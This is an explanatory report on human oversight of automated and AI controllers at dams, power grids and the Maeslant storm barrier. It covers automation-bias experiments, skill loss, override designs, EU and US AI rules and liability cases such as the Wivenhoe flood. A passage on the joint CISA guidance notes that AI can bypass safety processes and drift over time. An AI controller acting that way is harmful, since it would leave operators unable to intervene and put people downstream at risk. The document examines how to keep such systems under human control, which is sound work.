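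Operators need practice taking over from a controller that is making mistakes. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training simulator for plants that separate air into oxygen and nitrogen. At the highest level of training, the program deliberately sets wrong targets, coordinates adjustments badly or supplies inaccurate measurements, and trainees have to recognise the mistake and correct it by hand. This is closer to a real takeover than practising manual control on a plant that is running normally, because something has already gone wrong when the operator steps in.

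### Automation and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills operators need in emergencies. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks that couldn't be automated. Operators lose manual skills they don't use, and they find it hard to watch a display attentively for hours when almost nothing happens. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

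Bainbridge also pointed out a contradiction in using people to check a computer's decisions. If designers chose the computer because it weighs more information, and faster, than a person can, the person can't check its decisions in real time. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Operators get less practice at taking over when automation is more reliable. If a dam needs a manual takeover once every ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one about every fifty years. Most operators would retire without having taken over outside a simulator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

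Her argument was based mainly on analysis rather than experiment, but later research supports parts of it. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites studies in which automated information changed where people looked and made them cross-check less often. It also credits autopilots with making flying safer, partly by reducing fatigue, so a loss of manual skill doesn't show that a system is more dangerous overall. Measurements of skill loss among dam and grid operators are scarce.

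### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It can lead operators to approve every proposal, and the approval step then delays action without catching errors.

One of the clearest experiments comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that readers classified correctly fell sharply:

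| Readers | Correct with correct advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. The effect may not be the same size in control rooms. A grid operator would probably stop trusting a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, and operators can see the consequences of many gate commands within minutes.

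*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy cases, the estimated error rate was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets' training could explain the difference, but so could the way the academy selects its students.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. A control-room screen that lets operators approve a gate movement with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it would encourage them to accept wrong suggestions too.

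These laboratory results may overstate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their work, and when experts did show it on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts doing a familiar task, so expertise probably helps but isn't enough.

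### Operators who ignore advice or press the wrong button

People also ignore good advice. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. One of four groups had an AI system that suggested what to do when equipment failed. Many in that group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and several didn't notice the suggestions at first. Some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to follow the procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

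In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them did. The number of alarms seems to have overwhelmed them. Such overload lengthens the "understand" step in the time budget when time is short.

One participant accidentally shut down the whole plant by clicking the emergency shutdown button instead of the button for closing a window. Both buttons were blue. The mistake did no harm in a simulator, but at a hydropower station an unnecessary shutdown can suddenly lower the river or remove power from a strained grid. A cover over the button, a different colour or a short confirmation would reduce such mistakes, though a confirmation would also slow a real emergency stop.

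The participants had one hour of training, so professional operators would probably do better. The experiment is more useful for finding faults in the screens than for estimating how often a real operator would fail.

### AI assistants in European grid control rooms

European grid operators have so far mostly chosen tools that leave the decision to a person. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) proposed an assistant that would gather scattered information on one display and exchange information with the operator. A prototype in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) monitors the grid, proposes actions and predicts their effects. It makes recommendations in less than three seconds, and the operator confirms one before it is carried out. This shortens the search for a solution, but the operator still needs time to understand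 the problem and judge the recommendation.

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has put such a tool into a control room. Its GridOptions software looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and suggests ways of switching substations to relieve them. It shows several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, so the operator has to compare them rather than accept a single recommendation. This may reduce automation bias.

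*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. None failed, four needed no help, and the average success score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools was lower, at 69.2. Three also rated the workload, and the score was zero, meaning minimal effort, but the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results.

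The operators never received a poor recommendation during the test, so it shows that they could use the tool but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this next. A simple test would mix a few bad plans into a normal working day in the simulator and count how many the operators adopt.

In a later study at TenneT, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud while they worked. The operators had time to plan a day ahead but didn't yet know which lines would overload, and once they knew the problem, close to real time, they had little time to solve it. The researchers designed a different way of working for each period. A day ahead, the operator and the software explore several weather forecasts and prepare plans for each. During the day, they refine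 a set of plans for use as conditions change. After a sudden outage, the operator tells the software which region to search and allows it less than five minutes.

Even the fastest of these designs works in minutes, so it wouldn't have helped in Spain. It suits overloads that lines can tolerate for a while. Koster and colleagues present designs and a prototype screen, but haven't yet shown that operators make better decisions with them.

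AI4REALNET, which also covers railways and air traffic, plans broader tests. Its evaluation uses 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Programs simulate failures and cyberattacks, and the researchers measure workload and trust. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project has released its grid assistant, AINETUS, for anyone to use, so other operators can repeat such tests on their own grids.

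### The Maeslant barrier

The Dutch government chose almost the opposite arrangement for the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from North Sea storm surges. Two floating gates rest in docks on either side of the shipping channel. When a storm threatens, they swing out, meet in the middle and sink to the bottom. A computer system called BOS reads measurements and forecasts, decides whether the barrier should close and, if so, closes it. The barrier closes when the predicted water level is more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from the national water authority, Rijkswaterstaat.

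CGI, which developed BOS, says people were left out because an analysis found that manual control would limit the barrier's reliability, since people get about one decision in 1,000 wrong. The ministry therefore concluded that a computer would be safer. Lack of time was not the main reason, since forecasts give hours of warning. CGI calls the error figure scientifically proven, but human error rates vary greatly with the task, stress and available time, and CGI has an interest in defending the choice.

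The figure matters because the barrier was originally required to fail no more than once in 1,000 requested closures, counting the computers, motors, gates and everything else. If the equipment just met that requirement and a person who erred once in 1,000 times also had to approve each closure, the barrier would fail about twice in 1,000. Later assessments found that the barrier fell well short of that target, and the Dutch standard is now one failure in 100.

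Under the looser standard, a person's effect depends on the form of override. Suppose the automatic system fails in 10 of every 1,000 requested closures. Suppose also that a person could correct half of those failures, for example by closing the gates by hand after a software error, and that nine in ten of these attempts would succeed.

| Arrangement | Failures to close per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
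| Automatic system alone | 10 |
| A person must approve, and wrongly refuses once in 1,000 | 11 |
| A person can close the barrier if the system doesn't | 5.5 |

Requiring a person's approval makes the barrier slightly less reliable, while allowing manual takeover nearly halves the failures. If stress raised the person's error rate to 1 in 100, requiring approval would almost double the failures, to about 20. The actual arrangement is similar to the last row of the table. Rijkswaterstaat says no human intervention is needed in principle, but when it expects flooding, a team watches the automatic process and can intervene manually. The barrier is therefore evidence against requiring approval, but much weaker evidence against having people present.

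The barrier's record is encouraging but short. It opened in 1997 and has closed for storms in November 2007, January 2018 and December 2023, when high water triggered a fully automatic closure for the first time. A barrier that failed one time in ten would still have a 73 per cent chance of closing correctly three times in a row. Engineers would need about 300 closures without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was no worse than 1 in 100. Rijkswaterstaat also closes the barrier every year as a test, but that adds only a few dozen closures, mostly in calm weather.

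Engineers therefore have to calculate the system's reliability from that of its parts. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines events that this calculation may leave out. The best argument for keeping the team on site is that no list of such events can be complete, and people can respond to a failure that nobody listed.

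A closure also affects people other than those it protects. Ships can't enter or leave much of the port of Rotterdam until the barrier opens. The Rhine and the Meuse keep flowing and raise the water on the inland side. If the inland water rises higher than the sea, the barrier has to let water out. The difference in level can strain the gates, which were built mainly to resist the sea. *Improving the reliability of the Maeslant barrier in the Delta21 configuration* studies how this discharge procedure affects the chance that the barrier fails to close. People living outside the barrier get no protection from it. The designers settled these conflicts in advance by fixing the closing levels, so nobody has to weigh shipping delays against flooding during a storm.

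### When a person should be able to intervene

The case for human intervention is strongest when events go beyond what the designers expected. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems handle situations that resemble their training data but may behave unpredictably when one failure sets off others. People can reinterpret a situation, use information that no sensor provides and make moral choices. An operator who hears on the radio that a search party has entered the river can keep a gate shut even if opening it would break no operating limit. Sharma and Pursiainen also note that stress, too much information and bias impair human judgement in a crisis, so neither people nor software is reliable alone.

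The case against human intervention is strongest when the danger is well understood, the trigger is easy to measure and failing to act would be disastrous. A storm surge meets these conditions fairly well, and a short circuit meets them even better. In both cases, people have already decided whose interests come first, so the system can act without a new judgement.

A spillway gate can need different override arrangements in dry weather and in storms. In dry weather, the main danger is an unnecessary opening. Requiring approval for large openings blocks many mistaken commands, and the delay does little harm. In a storm, the main danger is a gate that stays shut, and waiting for an absent operator could let the reservoir overflow. The gate should therefore open automatically within its speed limit, and a person should be able to open it if the controller doesn't. The owner could switch from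 requiring approval to opening automatically when a second, independent sensor shows high water. An emergency stop should work in both cases, but in a storm somebody must then quickly decide how to release the water.

### Fewer people to step in

These arrangements assume that somebody is available. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI will gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure and leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want safeguards now, before the systems become too costly to change. Their warning is a forecast, not a measurement of staffing, but it follows from Bainbridge's argument. A company that rarely needs its operators has a financial reason to employ fewer of them, and those who remain get less practice.

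Some energy companies already plan for sites without staff. In the trade magazine POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy describes Yggdrasil, a Norwegian oil and gas project more than 150 kilometres offshore that should start production in 2027. Two of its three platforms will normally have nobody on board, and staff will run all three from a control room in Stavanger. Koch, whose company supplies the control systems, says human operators must retain final authority. Keeping people off a dangerous platform protects them, but if remote control fails, nobody will be there to operate the equipment by hand.

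Centralising control also means one person may have to handle several emergencies at once. Suppose one operator supervises ten dams, and a software update or a storm causes trouble at all of them. If each takeover takes 3.25 minutes, the operator finishes the last one after 32.5 minutes. Each dam might have passed its own override test, because the tests assumed the operator had nothing else to do. Before reducing staff, an owner should rehearse the worst plausible combination of failures with the smallest crew that would be on duty, including the journey to any gate they might have to move by hand.

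## Laws, licences and liability

Laws, licences and the prospect of a lawsuit are the main outside checks on how an owner automates and staffs a dam, a water network or a power grid. Legislators wrote the newest rules with AI in mind, but most of these rules protect the infrastructure itself or require documents about the software. Older rules that don't mention AI often do more to protect people outside the system, such as an angler on a gravel bank downstream of a dam.

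### Which AI counts as a safety component in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules people wrote, so it would probably not have applied to the controllers in the four dam accidents described earlier.

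The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the category a narrow meaning. Software qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only if a national government has designated the operator as a critical entity. The same program at a smaller, undesignated company is not high-risk. Programs that merely improve efficiency or cost don't qualify either, and an independent backup that could prevent the harm counts against classification. The draft's examples show where the Commission would draw the line:

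| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances for each quarter-hour | No |

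The third and fourth examples are hard to tell apart because in both, a program detects a problem and a person decides what to do. In the fourth, the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but finds no direct link to harm. By that reasoning, a program that forecasts inflow to a reservoir would not be high-risk, although a bad forecast can lead to a large release of water into the river.

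The EU then changed the definition in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. This can lead to a different result from the Commission's draft. Suppose the owner of the invented reservoir installs a camera with image recognition that keeps the gate shut while anyone is on the gravel bank. The camera clearly meets the July definition, but it might fail the draft's test because it protects people and does nothing for the dam.

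A learned policy that runs the gate to hold the water level is harder to classify. An explanatory passage in the regulation excludes systems that only optimise or automate, but the second half of the definition covers this policy because its malfunction could drown someone. However, the surge that followed the lowered setpoint involved no malfunction. A dam that only controls floods supplies neither water nor electricity, so AI there would probably fall outside the category whatever it did.

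The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the EU AI Act means. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

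### What the EU requires, and from when

An article on the legal news site Mondaq lists the duties that come with the high-risk label. Before selling a system, its provider must assess and manage the risks, document the design, build in automatic logs, make human oversight possible and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must keep monitoring the system after deployment. The deployer, here the dam or grid operator, must assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system. It must also keep the system's logs, suspend the system if it becomes dangerous and report serious incidents.

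The risk assessment covers foreseeable risks to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, which in principle includes people downstream. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system and be aware of automation bias. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk but sets no response time, so someone still has to work out how long an overseer has to intervene at each gate.

Article 27 of the Act exempts critical infrastructure from another duty on Mondaq's list, the assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. In this assessment, a public body or provider of public services identifies the groups the system could harm. Article 86, which lets people demand an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, also exempts critical infrastructure, so a household disconnected by a learned load-shedding program could not use it to find out why.

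These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

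*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system, so a company that sells one gate controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether retraining a controller on new river data counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a controller could behave quite differently after retraining and still be exempt.

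South Korea, where K-water runs automated treatment plants, has moved faster. Its Basic AI Act took effect in January 2026 and lists drinking-water production as a high-impact use. The operator of such a system must have a risk management plan, human supervision and measures to protect users. These requirements suit a water supply, where the people at risk are mostly users, better than they would suit a dam.

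### Montana's dropped shutdown requirement

Montana's legislature considered requiring operators to keep the ability to take over from AI, then removed the requirement. A committee draft, *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), shows both the original wording and the text that replaced it. The final version is the *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI that wholly or partly controls a critical facility | Only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
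| Human takeover | Ability to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time | None required |
| Operation without AI | A fallback and a plan to keep running, with yearly review and testing | None required |
| Risk management policy | Must contain the fallback and the plan | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

The act requires the operator to write the policy "after deploying the system". It sets no deadline, names no enforcer and doesn't require the operator to test the policy or show it to anyone. A plan written under federal rules is enough to comply. The act doesn't define "consequential decision". One of the frameworks it names is "ISO/IEC 4200", probably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

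As introduced, the bill would have indirectly helped people outside the system. A facility that can run without its AI is less likely to leave a town without water, and an operator who can switch the AI off can stop a dangerous release. The bill's phrase "within a reasonable amount of time" is vague, but after an accident at a fast-moving gate, a court could have asked whether ten minutes was reasonable. A court has much less to examine under the act as passed.

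The act's main purpose is to protect people's right to own and use computers. State and local restrictions that infringe this right must be narrowly tailored to a government interest "of the highest order". The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical facilities as an example of such an interest, but the final text lists the development of a risk management policy instead. A later rule requiring manual control of spillway gates could still pass this test, since preventing drownings is plainly a strong interest, but its defenders could not point to a matching example in the statute. The Mondaq article on high-risk AI still uses a title for the act that mentions shutdowns, so readers may think the act is stricter than it is.

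### California's bill on human approval

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025) went further than Montana's original text. As amended in March 2025, it would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to monitor their AI in real time, approve each of its actions beforehand, and assess their systems every year for risks, including mass casualties. It was not among the AI laws that California enacted in 2025.

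The bill would have covered few of these systems. It applied only to state agencies, which run some large dams, and so excluded private power companies and the California Independent System Operator, a non-profit corporation. Its list of sectors included energy but not water, though its general definition of critical infrastructure was probably broad enough to include water.

The bill made an exception where waiting for a person's approval would immediately destabilise a system, but only for automation that already existed. New AI equipment would have needed approval however fast it had to act. A better exception would depend on how quickly harm would occur, regardless of the device's age.

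### Grid rules and the joint guidance

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards for the grid are mandatory, and FERC can penalise a company for breaking them even unintentionally. Whether a violation caused by AI brings the same legal exposure as one caused by a person is an open question, according to an August article (Mondaq, 2026). Using AI probably would not excuse the company, because the standards bind the company, not the individual operator. Under NERC's guidelines, penalties depend partly on whether the company had a compliance programme and reported the violation itself, so a company that let an untested program run a power plant could be penalised more heavily than one that tested it.

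NERC's cybersecurity standards affect AI before and after deployment. Any system with access to important grid controls needs restricted access, checks for weaknesses and a controlled process for changes. Mondaq points out that this is difficult for models that change often. The change process also helps safety, because each retraining leaves a record that investigators can examine. But the standards protect the high-voltage grid as a whole and generally don't apply to local distribution lines. They also don't determine which households lose power.

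State utility commissions regulate those lines and the prices customers pay. According to Mondaq, none had issued guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. Only Arizona's commission had opened a formal inquiry, asking electricity, gas and water companies how they used AI in forecasting, purchasing and planning.

New York followed on 17 September. Utility Dive reports that its commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies within 60 days. The commission plans to compare those policies with accepted frameworks. Its concerns include "functional brittleness". A regulator can't set limits on programs it doesn't know about, but a list alone doesn't protect anyone. The order would be more useful if utilities also had to state, for each program, whom it could harm and how quickly a person could stop it.

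The most specific advice for operators is the guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its introduction warns that models can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety processes. The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, which is strong advice but not a ban. That advice leaves open how far the same caution applies to simpler models, such as the random forests in K-water's plants.

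This guidance is voluntary, but it could still matter in court. An operator who let a language model decide when to stop a turbine would have to explain why it did not follow the advice of nine government agencies.

### Licences and the limits of suing

A licence can protect people on a river without mentioning software. Conditions on minimum flow and ramp rate apply whether a person, a conventional controller or a learned policy moves the gate. FERC's dam safety regulations also require licensees to install any signs, lights, sirens or barriers that may reasonably be necessary to warn the public of changes in flow. This rule is more explicit about the danger and who is exposed to it than anything in the AI Act. However, it depends on inspectors noticing where people gather, and it doesn't cover dams run by the federal government.

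Suing over those federal dams is also difficult, because a 1928 law exempts the United States from liability for damage from floods or flood waters. In *United States v. James* (1986), the Supreme Court applied this law to people swept through open flood gates while using reservoirs for recreation. In 2001 the court narrowed the immunity somewhat, making it depend on whether the water that caused the damage was flood water. The immunity might therefore not cover water released from a reservoir in ordinary dry weather. But if AI began to recommend flood releases at federal dams, people downstream would often have no claim for damages, even after an obvious mistake.

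Property owners whose land is flooded by a government dam can also seek compensation without proving that its operators were careless. From 1993 to 2000, the US Army Corps of Engineers repeatedly departed from its operating manual for Clearwater Dam in Missouri, slowing releases to give farmers downstream a longer harvest. This prolonged flooding in a wildlife area in Arkansas and killed trees there. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that temporary flooding can count as a taking of property, for which the constitution requires compensation, and Arkansas eventually won $5.7 million. This kind of claim covers damage to land, so it would not help the family of someone who drowned.

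### Wivenhoe Dam and the Brisbane flood

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for Brisbane and holds back floods. In January 2011, after days of heavy rain, four engineers working in shifts released water to protect the dam, at a rate that reached about 7,500 cubic metres a second. Thousands of homes in Brisbane and Ipswich flooded. The litigation that followed is the fullest test so far of how courts judge a dam release against a written specification.

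The dam's manual ranked five objectives:

1. Keep the dam structurally safe.
2. Give urban areas the best possible protection from flooding.
3. Minimise disruption to rural life downstream.
4. Leave the reservoir at its normal full level after the flood.
5. Limit the effects on plants and animals along the river while the reservoir drains.

It turned the ranking into four strategies, and the choice among them depended mainly on how high the lake was likely to rise. The lake's normal full level was 67 metres.

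| Strategy | Main concern | Predicted peak of the lake | Largest flow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Rural life, including low bridges | Below 68.5 m | 1,900 |
| W2 | Transition from rural to urban protection | 68.5 to 74 m | 3,500 |
| W3 | Urban areas | 68.5 to 74 m | 4,000 |
| W4 | Safety of the dam | Above 74 m | No limit |

Whether the ranking put farmers' bridges or city homes first therefore depended on the predicted peak level of the lake. The manual called for the best available forecasts of rain and river flow, but the engineers relied largely on rain that had already fallen because they considered the forecasts unreliable. Suppose the lake would peak at 68.3 metres if the rain stopped and at 70 metres if the forecast rain fell. The first prediction leads to W1, with small releases that keep the bridges open. The second makes the city the main concern and justifies releasing more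 water early.

More than 6,000 flood victims brought a class action in New South Wales against Seqwater, which owned the dam, and against SunWater and the State of Queensland, which employed some of the engineers. In November 2019 the trial judge found the engineers negligent. He held that they should have followed the manual, taken account of the forecast rain and released more water sooner. Seqwater was liable for half of the damages, SunWater for 30 per cent and the state for 20 per cent.

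SunWater and the state agreed in early 2021 to pay A$440 million to settle their half. Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021. The appeal judges held that departing from the manual was not negligence in itself. Queensland law protects professionals whose conduct many respected practitioners in their field accept as competent, and the judges did not find that the engineers had fallen below the required standard. In 2022 the High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal. The victims kept the settlement but received nothing from Seqwater.

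A written specification was still useful in this case because it gave both sides a common list of priorities and a record of what the engineers were supposed to consider. But it couldn't replace a judgement about competent practice, partly because it allowed different views about forecasts. To show that the releases had caused damage, the claimants also needed simulations of what other releases would have done. Richens and colleagues define harm using the same comparison with a default action, and the choice of default was one of the main disputes between the parties.

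### When software decides the release

If a learned policy had operated Wivenhoe Dam, a court would have had to adapt the test of professional practice, because a program has no professional peers. The court would probably have examined the decisions of the people who selected the program, tested it and let it run, which might have been made years before the flood. The choice of a weight in the objective function, or the decision to leave out rain forecasts, would then have mattered as much as anything that happened during the flood.

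The Wivenhoe appeal also makes it doubtful that "the program followed the manual" would be a complete defence. If competent engineers would have departed from the manual in an unusual storm, the owner might be negligent for using software that couldn't, or for having nobody on duty to override it. Software that can depart from the manual is no easier to defend. It might do less damage on average but flood one village that the manual would have spared, and the residents could argue that no engineer had decided to flood them.

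Investigators can give a saved program the same readings again and see whether it makes the same decision, which they can't do with an engineer who was on duty in 2011. They can also change the rain forecast to see how that affects the decision. This works only if the owner has kept the exact version of the program, its inputs and any commands a person changed. The AI Act requires logs that would help, but only for high-risk systems. Dam owners outside the EU would be wise to keep such logs too.

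It is also unclear who would pay. Mondaq's August article names three possible claims in the United States: against the vendor for a defective product, against the plant's owner for careless testing or supervision, and, if AI controls safety-critical equipment, for an abnormally dangerous activity, which requires no proof of carelessness. It adds that standard insurance policies may exclude losses involving AI. An owner could then be liable for a flood but unable to pay the victims, so a licensing authority has good reason to check the owner's insurance before approving an automated gate.

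A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. Injured people, including bystanders, will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A controller that misreads a sensor is fairly clearly defective, but it is much harder to classify one that does what its buyer specified if the specification ignored effects on the river. The vendor would blame the owner's settings, and the owner would reply that a gate controller should come with a limit on how fast it can make the river rise.
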